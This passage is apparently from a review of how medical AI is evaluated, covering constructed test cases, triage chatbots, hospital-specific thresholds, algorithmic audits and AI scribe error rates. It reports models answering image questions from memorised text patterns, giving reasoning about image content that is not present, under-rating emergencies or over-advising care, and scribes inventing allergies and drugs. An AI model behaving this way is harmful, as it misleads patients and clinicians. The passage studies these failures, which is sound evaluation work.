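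The method is also poor at finding blind spots. When the researchers let it change any measurement, it mainly lowered oxygen and body temperature late in the record, because those had the most influence on the LSTM's prediction. Blood sugar had almost no influence, so the method would rarely change it. The researchers found this blind spot by varying blood sugar directly.

### Rebalanced data and simpler models

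Training can leave a model less accurate on rare cases such as deaths, so developers often rebalance the data. One method, SMOTE, creates artificial records of patients who died by blending real ones, and another gives each real death more weight in training. Pias and colleagues found that neither made the LSTM reliably better at recognising dangerous vital signs, and in some tests the rebalanced models did worse. SMOTE can't produce values outside the range of the records it blends. If every patient who died had a breathing rate above 8, for example, it can't create one with a rate of 5.

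Simpler models that used hand-made features did no better overall. Logistic regression was the best of the three on coma scores but by far the worst when several vital signs were abnormal. When all six were dangerously high, it lowered its risk estimate in every case. This is partly because raising a vital sign can move the estimate in only one direction, so very slow and very fast breathing can't both increase it. Among the other models that used the summary numbers, a random forest (a combination of many decision trees) responded well to most vital signs but missed very fast breathing, and two other tree-based models hardly responded at all.

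So end-to-end training isn't the main cause of these failures. All the models learned only from patient records, which contain few extreme values, and had no explicit information about which values are dangerous. Pias and colleagues suggest applying medical rules first, so that obvious emergencies never reach the model. A rule that raises an alarm below eight breaths a minute would pass the slow-breathing test without any training. But Pias and colleagues warn that writing such rules for records that change over time may take a lot of work.

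### A tumour almost a metre wide

The same researchers tested networks that predict five-year survival after a diagnosis of breast or lung cancer. The breast cancer network raised no alert for any tumour size, but it raised one for 66.4% of the cases in which cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. When size, spread and grade were all severe, it raised an alert in at least 90% of cases. The lung cancer network raised an alert for 80.1% of the tumour-size cases and 92.9% of the lymph-node cases.

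These tests are the least convincing in the paper. The researchers varied tumour size up to 986 millimetres, so some of the invented patients had a breast tumour almost a metre wide. They also treated tumours under 20 millimetres as cases that should trigger an alert, although 87.3% of the breast cancer patients in their data survived for five years. Even among patients with grade 3 cancer, which grows quickly, 81% survived, so a network that predicted death for every grade 3 patient would pass the grade 3 test but be wrong for about four in five real patients.

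### Taking away the image

One test for models that read both images and text is to delete the image. If nobody could answer the question without it, the model should decline to answer or do no better than guessing.

In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested six general-purpose models on multiple-choice questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*, with and without the images. They also picked out 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed require the image. Each cell in the table shows accuracy with the image and then without it.

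| Model | JAMA, 1,141 questions | NEJM, 743 questions | 175 questions that require the image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 86.6% → 82.9% | 80.9% → 67.6% | 66.3% → 37.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.8% → 74.9% | 80.0% → 65.0% | 67.4% → 37.1% |
| OpenAI o3 | 84.8% → 82.7% | 80.9% → 67.0% | 61.7% → 37.7% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 80.5% → 78.4% | 75.9% → 66.5% | 58.9% → 33.7% |
| GPT-4o | 69.9% → 68.9% | 66.9% → 37.3% | 46.3% → 3.4% |
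| DeepSeek-VL2 | 38.2% → 32.6% | 33.2% → 25.3% | not given |

GPT-5 kept 96% of its JAMA score without the images. Clinicians who reviewed the JAMA questions judged that most can be answered from the text alone, so this result doesn't necessarily reflect a flaw in the model. But it does make a high JAMA score poor evidence that a model can read medical images.

The last column is more worrying. Guessing would get about 35 of the 175 questions right, but GPT-5 got 66, even though the text of these questions may be no more than "What is the diagnosis?" with five options. Gu and colleagues suggest that the models relied on patterns in the text or had memorised questions that are available online. GPT-4o scored far below chance because it often refused to answer. A clinician would want it to refuse, but this kind of scoring counts a refusal as an error. The researchers had told every model to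 reply only with an option, which discouraged refusals.

### Shuffled options and swapped images

Other tests in the paper used the same 175 questions. When the researchers shuffled the options without showing the image, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 lost between four and six percentage points, while o4-mini's score didn't change. When they shuffled the options with the image shown as well, GPT-5 gained almost five points. These changes amount to about ten questions each, so chance could explain much of them.

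Replacing the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions had a larger effect. After the researchers replaced all four, GPT-5 scored 20% without the image, the same as guessing, and 90.9% with it. Its earlier advantage over guessing without the image therefore seems to have come from the original wrong options. One likely reason is that question writers choose wrong answers that resemble the right one, which can give the right one away.

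Gu and colleagues also replaced the image in each of 40 questions with one showing a disease from the wrong options, so that the correct answer changed. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. The researchers interpret this as reliance on memorised pairs of images and answers. That seems too strong, because a model that ignored the new image and repeated its old answer would have scored close to zero. The new images came from an internet image search and may also have been harder to read, as the researchers acknowledge.

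In the last test, prompting the models to reason step by step lowered accuracy for most of them. A manual review found correct answers supported by descriptions of things that weren't in the image. A tester can't assume that an answer depends on the written reasoning in the way that a staged system's output depends on its intermediate results.

### Chatbots and urgent symptoms

Researchers test medical chatbots with vignettes, short written descriptions of invented patients. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of OpenAI's consumer health product, which was running on a version of GPT-5-mini. The test took place between 9 and 11 January 2026, days after the product's launch. The researchers wrote 60 vignettes and varied each in 16 ways, for instance by changing the patient's race or adding a friend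 who said the problem was nothing serious. The chatbot had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department now.

The chatbot chose a less urgent option for 33 of 64 emergency responses, or 51.6%. It also recommended too much care in 64.8% of the cases that patients could have managed at home, though it never sent those patients to an emergency department. The 64 emergency responses came from only four vignettes that covered two conditions. Of the 33 errors, 28 concerned an asthma attack and the other five diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. In a separate test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, the chatbot made no such errors in 128 responses.

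ChatGPT Health can display a banner with a crisis line for people at risk of suicide. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only the symptoms, but in none when it also included normal test results. Ramaswamy and colleagues describe the banner as a feature of the platform, so a separate component may control it, and the fault may not lie in the language model.

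### The same vignettes with later models

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues gave the 60 vignettes to six later models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They couldn't test ChatGPT Health because it wasn't available in their region. They used the original prompt, which required a letter from A to D, and three variations on it.

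| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Correct, all 60 vignettes | Emergencies rated too low |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Letter, with explanation | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

The last column covers the same four emergency vignettes. All the errors with the original prompt concerned the asthma patient whose message gave no measurements. Every free-text answer scored as too low still recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. For the diabetic patient without test results, the models typically advised checking blood sugar and ketones at once, being seen that day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. The two language models that scored the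 answers had to reduce this advice to a single letter.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues argue that the format accounts for much of the headline failure rate. They add that each format prompted new answers, so they can't fully separate changes in the advice from changes in how it was scored. Their results are also hard to compare fairly with the 51.6%, because they ran only one of the 16 versions of each vignette. On those versions, ChatGPT Health had rated one of the four emergencies as less urgent than it was.

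They also dispute some of the labels. Three physicians on the original study had agreed closely that the asthma patient needed the emergency department, but a physician who reviewed answers for the later study thought a same-day appointment was acceptable for the patient without measurements. That is one doctor's opinion, but it concerns the condition behind most of the original errors.

According to Medical Economics, an OpenAI spokesperson said in response to the original study that ChatGPT Health was available to only a limited number of users and that the company was still improving its safety. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* reports better results for GPT-5.5 Instant on the company's own health evaluations, but those results don't establish whether the product still makes the asthma error.

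*Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested newer chatbot versions on different cases. On 15 August 2026, the researchers put 50 vignettes in Chinese to six chatbots, three times each. GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek V4, Qwen 3.8-MAX and Ant Afu recommended emergency care in every response to an emergency vignette. Kimi 3.0 did so in 98.7% and Claude Opus 4.8 in 93.3%. The chatbots were much worse at recognising when a patient could stay at home, with success rates from 51.5% to 87.9%. Urologists judged 3.1% of the 900 responses dangerous.

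Overcaution was also the more common error in *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice*. With the default prompt, the models recognised both emergency cases every time but only 13.4% of the cases suited to self-care. By contrast, *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* found that a model repeatedly gave advice that was not urgent enough for Japanese vignettes with warning signs. A chatbot's stated confidence doesn't seem to help users spot such mistakes. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots rated an emergency too low 23 times and reported high confidence each time.

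### Letting the symptoms come out gradually

Most of these vignettes give the chatbot everything at once, but real patients often leave out something important until someone asks. In *CARE-Bench*, Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026) therefore revealed the symptoms in up to three steps and scored the advice at each step. They tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

When the right response was to ask for more information, the models did so 19.0% of the time. A short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented raised the rate to 33.5%. Many recommended a non-urgent appointment instead, which could end the conversation before the patient mentioned a warning sign. Even with the instruction, GPT-5.5 failed to recommend urgent care in 9.8% of the cases that needed it, and Claude Opus 4.7 in 13.7%.

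These cases also have weaknesses. GPT-5.5 helped rewrite them from real medical exchanges and also classified every model's answers. A doctoral student in public health checked the cases that the process had flagged, and a medical trainee reviewed those that needed clinical judgement. In an audit of 120 answers, one human reviewer agreed with GPT-5.5's classification 95% of the time and another agreed 85% of the time. This agreement is high enough to show that models often fail to ask questions, but probably not to rank models with close scores. Hua and colleagues also point out that real patients may answer indirectly or misunderstand, which their invented patients never do.

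### Automated search for failures

People can write only so many vignettes, so some researchers have automated the search for failures. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) describe one such tool, SURF, in *Chunky Post-Training*. They used it on general chatbots rather than medical products. A tester describes a kind of failure, such as wrongly contradicting the user. SURF randomly selects up to five prompt features, such as "the query is in Russian", from a long list, and a language model writes a prompt with all of them. Another model scores how badly the chatbot's answer fails, from 0 to 100. SURF is then more likely to select features from high-scoring prompts in the next round. After several rounds of about 360 prompts each, the search concentrates on combinations of features that produce the failure.

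Murray and colleagues found errors that few people would have thought to test for. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13. Given a message from a parent who had accidentally locked a child in a room, Claude Opus 4.5 treated it as a riddle. Many failures persisted when the researchers reworded the prompts. Using an open model with public training data, they traced several failures to accidental patterns in the examples used to teach it how to respond. These patterns resemble the shortcuts in X-ray collections.

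A similar search could look for emergencies in which a medical chatbot tells the patient to wait, using details such as a reassuring friend or normal test results. Scoring the answers would be difficult. A language model can easily detect a contradiction about 5 + 8, but if it makes the same error about asthma as the chatbot, it will mark the dangerous answer as correct. Doctors would have to check a sample of the answers that passed as well as those that failed.

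### What a pass or a fail proves

If a constructed case is correctly labeled and could occur, one failure on it proves that the model can make that error. It doesn't show how often the error would affect patients. The 177,507 intensive-care cases can't be used to estimate that rate, because they are mostly variations on five people rather than a random sample of patients.

A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, because a model that handles one emergency correctly may mishandle another. ChatGPT Health handled stroke and anaphylaxis correctly every time but sent most patients with asthma emergencies to a later appointment.

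The objection that constructed cases are unrealistic or badly labelled is strong for the metre-wide tumour and reasonable for the asthma vignettes, but much weaker when testers compare two versions of the same plausible patient. Testers don't need to know a patient's exact risk of suicide to see that normal blood tests are no reason to remove a crisis line.

Ramaswamy and colleagues released all their vignettes so others could repeat the test on later models, but developers can now train on those vignettes too. If a future chatbot gets the asthma case right, testers will need new asthma cases to find out whether it has learned more than the published answer.

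## Audits of errors and validation at a second hospital

Constructed cases reveal only the failures that a tester thinks to test for. Researchers can also run a model on real patients, ideally at a hospital that supplied none of its training data, and then examine each of its errors. A team in Adelaide did both with a model that had outperformed radiologists, and found problems that its test scores had not shown.

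### Better than five radiologists

Up to 10% of patients with a suspected hip fracture get no diagnosis from their first X-ray and need further imaging. Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022), in *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, tested a network intended to improve on this. They trained it on 45,786 images of single hips from the Royal Adelaide Hospital, of which 4,861 showed a fracture. Separate programs located each hip and excluded those with metal implants, but the network itself computed a score directly from the cropped image. There was some reason to expect the network to work at other hospitals, because Badgeley and colleagues had found that an Adelaide hip-fracture model did not depend on the shortcuts their own detector used.

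The test covered 200 hips with a fracture and 200 without, all from patients outside the training set. The network's AUC was 0.994, compared with 0.969 for five radiologists reading the same films.

Part of that gap comes from how the researchers counted uncertain readings. Readers could call a fracture definite, likely, unlikely or absent, and only "definite" counted as finding one. In a second analysis that also counted "likely", the radiologists' AUC rose to 0.985. The same issue affects software that can return an uncertain result. *Evaluating artificial intelligence in the diagnosis of hip fractures* reports a sensitivity of 97.4% and a specificity of 86.5%, but those percentages exclude the 52 of 539 patients for whom the software reported "doubt". The software correctly reported no fracture in only 256 of the 346 patients without one, or 74%.

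### The same order, the wrong threshold

The Adelaide team had chosen an operating point of 0.62 in advance. At that threshold, the network detected 191 of the 200 fractures and raised one false alarm. The team then ran it, unchanged, on 81 hips from Stanford University Medical Center in California, 40 of them fractured. The AUC was 0.980, not significantly different from before, but at 0.62 the network detected only 30 of the 40 fractures, so sensitivity fell from 95.5% to 75.0%. Although the sample was small, chance alone is very unlikely to explain a drop that large.

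The AUC can stay the same because it depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose that at one hospital three fractured hips score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80, and three healthy hips score 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. Every fracture outranks every healthy hip, so the AUC is 1, and a threshold of 0.62 separates the two groups. At a second hospital, the X-ray machine produces a slightly different contrast, which halves every score. The order hasn't changed, so the AUC is still 1. But the fractures now score 0.475, 0.45 and 0.40, all below the threshold, so the model flags none of them.

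The Adelaide researchers next looked for a threshold that would bring sensitivity at Stanford back above 95%, and found 0.0001. This raised sensitivity to 97.4% but cut specificity from 100% to 87.8%. The last two columns of the table apply these rates to 1,000 hips, assuming that 14% are fractured, as in Adelaide's emergency department.

| Hospital and threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Fractures missed | False alarms |
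| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adelaide, 0.62 | 95.5% | 99.5% | 6 | 4 |
| Stanford, 0.62 | 75.0% | 100% | 35 | 0 |
| Stanford, 0.0001 | 97.4% | 87.8% | 4 | 105 |

This evidence is too weak to justify using the model at Stanford with a threshold of 0.0001. With only 40 fractures, a sensitivity above 95% means missing no more than one, so the second-lowest score among the fractures determines the threshold. One different patient could have changed it substantially. The researchers also chose the threshold using the same 81 hips they used to measure its performance, which tends to make the performance look better than it is. They present the threshold as an illustration, and conclude that the model would be "clinically unusable" at a new hospital without a local process for setting one.

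### Thresholds at other hospitals

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues believed theirs was the first report of this problem in medical AI. Later studies have found it elsewhere, sometimes in a much worse form. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks of different designs on the NIH chest X-rays and tested them at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. One network's sensitivity for oedema (fluid in the lungs) fell from 42.4% at the NIH to 0.8% at Stanford, where it detected oedema in one of the 121 films that showed it. Its AUC for oedema there was still 0.83.

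Sensitivity can also rise at a second hospital. The other network's sensitivity for atelectasis, the partial collapse of a lung, rose from 49.5% at the NIH to 70.0% at Stanford, so a hospital can't simply lower every threshold as a precaution. Some of these changes may come from the labels rather than the images, because software extracted the NIH labels from written reports, while panels of radiologists labelled the Stanford films.

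The same problem also occurs outside end-to-end models and imaging. *REDE* (2026) found it in cancer tests that measure gene activity, including some that use only a short list of genes. A difference between laboratories or groups of patients moved the scores of tumour and healthy samples together past a fixed threshold, without changing how the samples ranked. A staged design would not necessarily prevent this, but it might make the cause easier to find, as the tissue map did when De Fauw and colleagues' eye system was given images from an unfamiliar scanner.

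Changing the threshold can't fix every failure at a new hospital. *Cyst-X* (2025) tested networks that judge the risk of pancreatic cysts on MRI scans, choosing thresholds with data from six centres and applying them at a seventh. At one held-out centre, a network had an accuracy of 85.6% and a specificity of 92.4%, but a sensitivity of only 12.5%. Lowering the threshold would help if the network still generally ranked dangerous cysts above harmless ones. Otherwise, it would mostly add false alarms.

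### Choosing a threshold locally

Chapagai and colleagues recommend that each hospital retune a model's thresholds on a sample of its own patients before using the model. *TRUST* (2026) shows how to do this using separate patients to choose and test the threshold. It applied a breast-screening model to a new collection of mammograms without changing the weights, chose the threshold on 20% of the cases, and measured performance once on the other 80%.

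This takes many patients. If a hospital sets a threshold and then finds that the model catches 38 of 40 new fractures, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 83% to 99%. If the model catches 190 of 200, the interval narrows to about 91% to 98%. When 14% of hips are fractured, the hospital would need to determine whether each of about 1,430 hips is fractured to collect 200 fractures. A large hospital could do that from its archive, but a small clinic might take years.

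A hospital that knows how common a disease is may be able to adjust a model's threshold without labeling its own cases. *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026) studied models that detect pneumonia in children's X-rays. Adjusting the threshold with an outside estimate of how common pneumonia was, and no labels from the test patients, raised the average of sensitivity and specificity from 78.7% to 86.3%. The best possible threshold would have given 87.0%. The paper doesn't recommend this as a general rule, because it works only if the estimate is credible, and a hospital adopting a model to find missed cases may not have a credible estimate.

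### Three errors in six hips

Changing the threshold trades missed fractures against false alarms, but it doesn't change which hips the model ranks wrongly. A radiologist in Adelaide reviewed all ten errors from the 400-hip test to look for patterns. Abnormal bones appeared among them more often than expected, so the team went back through the test set and labelled every such case. There were six, with either Paget's disease, which disturbs the normal structure of bone, or a severely deformed femoral head, the ball of the hip joint. The network was wrong on three of these six, compared with 2.5% of all hips in the test. Two of the three errors were missed fractures, and the other was the network's only false alarm of the test.

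Three errors in six is 50%, but six cases are too few to pin down the true rate. The lower end of a 95% confidence interval is the error rate p at which three or more errors would occur only 2.5% of the time:

1 − (1 − p)^6 − 6p(1 − p)^5 − 15p²(1 − p)^4 = 0.025

The three subtracted terms are the chances of no errors, one error and two errors. The solution is p ≈ 0.118, which is the lower end of the interval. Because half the cases were errors, the interval is symmetrical, and its upper end is 0.882. The true error rate for such hips could therefore be anywhere from about 12% to 88%.

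Even 12% is nearly five times the overall rate. But the radiologist noticed this group because it contained errors. Anyone who studies ten errors is likely to find a feature that several share, and the interval doesn't account for the many other features that could have stood out.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that an audit aims to discover possible sources of harm, not to demonstrate a statistically robust effect. That aim justifies doing the audit and warning clinicians about Paget's disease straight away, but it wouldn't justify telling them that the model is wrong half the time. The team would need more cases for that. If the network failed on 50 of 100 such hips from an archive, for example, the interval would narrow to about 40% to 60%.

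The radiologist also found a missed fracture in which the broken bone had plainly moved out of place. The subgroup scores did not reveal this error. The network's AUC was 1.000 for both severely and moderately displaced fractures, while the radiologists' AUC for severely displaced fractures was 0.946. An AUC rounded to three decimals barely changes if one fracture scores below the threshold but still above nearly all the healthy hips.

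The team looked for a cause using heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced the score. The heatmaps tended to highlight the inner edge of the neck of the femur, part of a curve called Shenton's line that radiologists also check. They rarely highlighted the outer edge, even where the break was obvious. In the missed fracture, the displaced pieces happened to form a plausible inner curve, which might be why the network missed it. The researchers caution that they can't conclude much from a single error.

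Chapagai and colleagues tested whether heatmaps can identify errors and found that they did so poorly. Maps for wrong flags usually looked as anatomically plausible as maps for correct ones. Adding a measure of plausibility to the networks' own confidence improved the detection of errors by at most 0.011 in AUC. Confidence alone was somewhat more useful. Keeping only the more confident half of the flags lowered the share of false ones by 6 to 14 percentage points, but also discarded some correct flags. A plausible heatmap is therefore not a reason to trust a diagnosis, though heatmaps can suggest what to test next.

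### The steps of an audit

The Adelaide team followed the procedure in *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022), which adapts a general framework for auditing AI. The procedure's five steps are scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection.

During scoping, auditors write down who will use the system, on which patients, and for what benefit. They also list the outcomes that would be unacceptable. If the hip model detected a fracture, the patient would be admitted under the orthopaedic team. The hoped-for benefits included faster surgery and fewer unnecessary scans.

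In mapping, auditors follow the patient's path through the hospital and list what could go wrong at each point, which engineers call a failure modes and effects analysis. They score each risk for severity, likely frequency and how easily staff would detect the failure before it did harm, then combine the scores into a "risk priority number". The hip audit scored severity from 1 (minor, no injury) to 4 (catastrophic, possible injury or death), and frequency from 1 (at most once in six months) to 4 (several times a day). It left out the detection score because staff could not easily detect most of the failures. Liu and colleagues stress that the numbers only rank the risks and don't measure safety, and that no particular number makes a system acceptable.

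Auditors then collect the test data, a description of the training data, earlier evaluations and, if possible, the model. Developers rarely share the weights, but auditors can learn nearly as much by submitting new cases and reading the outputs. If the system has several components, such as one that outlines an organ and another that classifies it, the auditors collect material on each, so they have more to examine than in an end-to-end system.

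Auditors start by reviewing individual errors, as in the review that found the abnormal bones. They also compare the model's performance across groups of patients. They can take some groups, such as age and sex, directly from the records, but groups based on clinical knowledge of the task, such as types of fracture, may need new labels. Finally, auditors deliberately change the input to see which changes make the model fail, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they swapped the markers on chest X-rays.

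In the last step, reflection, auditors decide what to do. A developer can retrain the model, move the threshold or narrow the intended use. A hospital can require a person to check the output, withhold the model from some patients or stop using it. The developer and hospital can also agree in advance on a minimum performance below which the hospital will switch the model off. For the hip model, the suggested response was to monitor its results on deformed hips and exclude patients with them if more cases confirmed the problem. Exclusion works only if staff can recognise those patients before the model processes the X-ray.

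Liu and colleagues also say that an audit before deployment can provide a baseline adverse event rate for later monitoring. This is hard to reconcile with the Adelaide team's reply, although the two papers share an author. An audit of enough representative patients can estimate a rate, but a search through ten errors can't. Liu and colleagues don't settle who should do the audits, which require clinical and computing skills that few people combine.

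### Collapsed lungs that doctors had already treated

The Adelaide data had no label for abnormal bones, so the model's errors on them were hidden in the average until a radiologist noticed them. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, describe this as a general problem. A label such as "lung cancer" covers several kinds of tumour that look different and may need different treatment. If a model does badly on an uncommon kind, good results on the common ones can hide this. They found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subgroups.

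Its most worrying example is pneumothorax. Zech and colleagues had warned that a network might learn to recognise the chest tube used to treat the condition. The 2019 paper measured this effect in a network trained on the NIH X-rays. A radiologist reviewing the network's errors noticed that many missed cases had no tube, then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set by whether a tube was present. About 80% had one. The network's AUC was 0.94 for cases with a tube, 0.77 for those without, and 0.87 overall. It therefore performed far worse on untreated patients, who most need to be flagged, than it did overall.

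Coarse labels and a misleading feature in the data caused this failure, so a simpler model trained on the same films could have made the same mistake.

Researchers can find hidden subgroups by reviewing a model's errors, or by having an expert list the important subgroups beforehand and label them in the test set. A radiologist labeled subgroups this way in the Adelaide hip data, where sensitivity was 98.1% overall but 90.0% for subtle fractures and 91.1% for fractures through the middle of the femoral neck. But an expert may not think of every important subgroup, and someone reviewing errors may not notice a rare one.

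### Software that looks for failing groups

The third approach in the 2019 paper was clustering, in which a program sorts images into groups with similar features and a tester then compares the groups' error rates. On the pneumothorax films, only 17% of the high-error group had a chest tube, compared with 84% of the low-error group. The program had largely separated films with tubes from films without them, even though it had no labels for tubes. On a collection of bone X-rays, however, its groups barely differed in the features the researchers were looking for.

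Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) later tried a more elaborate version in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*. They used a collection of 223,228 chest X-rays to train a network to recognise an enlarged heart. A second, general-purpose network described each image as a list of numbers. A clustering program then used these descriptions and the first network's predictions to sort the images into 15 groups. Sensitivity ranged from 10% to 98% across these groups, but only from 39% to 60% across groups based on recorded information such as age, sex and type of film.

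That comparison exaggerates the method's advantage, because the program used the network's own predictions to form the groups. Sorting films only by whether the network flagged them would produce one group with a sensitivity of 100% and another with 0%, even if the patients in each group had nothing else in common. The group with a sensitivity of 98% looks like a case of this, since its main distinguishing feature was high scores and its specificity was 2%. AUC is a better guide here, though an imperfect one, and only that group's AUC (0.67) differed significantly from the rest.

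Some of the other groups seem medically meaningful. One with low accuracy included many patients with pacemakers. When the researchers retrained the network to do better on that group, the average of sensitivity and specificity on films with pacemakers rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. They had only 200 such films, so this could be chance. Other groups had no obvious explanation. Two had similar descriptions but sensitivities of 39% and 15%. Bissoto and colleagues suggest that a hospital could still send patients in a weak group to a specialist without knowing what those patients have in common.

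Researchers can test whether such programs identify the right patients by planting a failure. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, trained small chest X-ray classifiers on deliberately flawed data and then used a program to find the resulting weakness. The table shows how many of the ten most typical images in the group it found had the planted feature. For comparison, the second column shows the share of all misclassified images that had it.

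| Planted flaw | All errors | Clustering on images | Best result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misleading link with medical devices | 47.2% | 56.7% | 63.8% (images and file data) |
| Too few side-on films | 30.1% | 62.1% | 90.9% (file data only) |
| Wrong labels on frontal films | 67.2% | 66.7% | 74.4% (reports and file data) |

The file data recorded whether a film was taken from the side, which makes the 90.9% less impressive. When the flaw was wrong labels, clustering on the images did no better than looking through all the errors. Results improved when the affected group made up 30% of the test films instead of 20%.

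A program can also sort films by how much fine detail they contain relative to broad, smooth shading, regardless of what they show. This ratio can vary with the scanner and the image-processing software. In *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) sorted films this way to test a network trained on Stanford films. For fluid around the lungs on NIH films, the network's AUC was 0.645 on an unusual set of films and at least 0.824 for every group defined by age, sex or view. In two of nine comparisons on films from other collections, however, the network did better on the unusual films than on the rest. The researchers, who work for the medical imaging company AZmed, could not explain the differences by looking at the films or the patients' records.

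*Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids unexplained groups by using only named characteristics. Its system, CAPRA, is calibrated on a small set with the true values, then estimates missing information, such as a patient's age or the image quality, from the image itself. On eye photographs, CAPRA's groups matched the most important known division in 83.3% of cases, against 37.6% for clustering on the images alone. On chest X-rays, a rival method did better, with 84.2% to CAPRA's 70.5%. CAPRA's results are easier for a clinician to act on. But it can't find a failing group unless somebody has named the relevant characteristic in advance, so it would miss Paget's disease unless bone disease was on the list.

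The 2019 program and the one tested on planted flaws need the diagnoses to sort the images. The others can form groups without them, but testers still need the right answers to measure how often the model fails in each group. Rare groups are even harder to detect. Any of these searches could easily have missed the six hips with abnormal bones in Adelaide, which made up 1.5% of the test set. The planted flaws affected at least 20%, the 2019 program compared only clusters of more than 100 images, and Halimi and colleagues pooled any cluster with fewer than ten.

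## Products in use, incident reports and recalls

Once a hospital starts using a model, staff seldom learn the right answer for every patient, so many errors go unnoticed. AI scribes, which record a consultation and draft the clinician's note, are easier to study than most products because anyone with the recording can compare it with the note. Scribes have also spread quickly. About 40% of family doctors in the UK say they have used one, according to the University of Edinburgh's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients’ experiences*.

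### One note in three

In August 2026, Fox, Markham and colleagues (*One note in three*) ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, which they call A, B and C. The consultations were British role-plays between real clinicians and actors, simulated American clinic visits, and 40 scenarios the researchers wrote. The scribes produced 565 notes.

Language models did most of the checking. Claude Opus 5 read every note 12 times, usually looking for one kind of error each time. It proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Claude Opus 5 and a second model, GPT-5.5, then each read the full note and transcript and tried to refute each of these. Their instructions were to reject anything that was a paraphrase, a justified inference, a normal convention of note-writing or medically trivial, and to reject when in doubt. An error counted if both models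 upheld it, or if only one did and a third model agreed.

By this definition, 177 of the 565 notes (31.3%, 95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%) contained at least one error. There were 618 errors in total, but some are the same mistake found on different passes. One way of grouping them gives about 265 distinct mistakes.

Claude Opus 5 graded 617 of the 618 for severity. It rated 476 as critical, 140 as less serious and one as trivial. Critical meant that the error could plausibly change treatment or endanger the patient. These shares are weak evidence about scribe errors in general, because the earlier steps had already removed most of the trivial ones.

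The largest group of errors concerned allergies and medication. A patient took ibuprofen for menstrual cramps, but Scribe C recorded nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, and Scribe B recorded an aspirin allergy. A doctor who believed that note might withhold aspirin during a heart attack. Scribes B and C also recorded physical examinations in their notes of telephone consultations, and all three scribes recorded some planned tests or treatments as already done.

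A physician on the research team reviewed 21 of the errors and nine possible errors that the models had rejected, without knowing which were which. The physician upheld 20 of the 21 errors, but also all nine rejected ones. An independent clinician upheld all 12 errors and all four rejected ones they reviewed. The models may have been stricter than doctors would be, or the two reviewers may have tended to agree with whatever they were shown.

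No scribe had access to a patient record, which in a real clinic would often supply the patient's name and sex. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the rate from 31.3% to 24.8%. The consultations involved no real patients, and the study did not measure how many errors a clinician would have corrected before signing. Fox and colleagues sell evaluation tools, so they stand to gain if buyers worry about error rates, although they used none of their own products in the study.

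### How strict to be

Fox and colleagues also measured how much the result depended on the reviewer. They took 115 of the notes, with 1,295 possible errors, and compared four ways of judging them.

| Reviewer and instruction | Possible errors upheld | Notes with at least one error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5, told to refute | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, told to refute | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with a third model to settle disagreements | 10.3% | 27.8% |
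| Claude Opus 5, told to review the note as if before signing | 79.0% | 96.5% |

So a company could truthfully report that either 28% or 97% of the same notes contained an error. The lower figure is more useful for finding dangerous notes, and the higher one for estimating how much editing a clinician would want to do.

Another method counts sentences instead of notes. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), 50 doctors checked notes that a language model wrote from 25 of the same British role-plays. The model used 18 different sets of instructions or steps to write them. Two doctors read each sentence of a note and marked it as a hallucination if nothing in the transcript supported it. They also marked each medically relevant sentence of the transcript that was missing from the note. An error was major if it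 could change the diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

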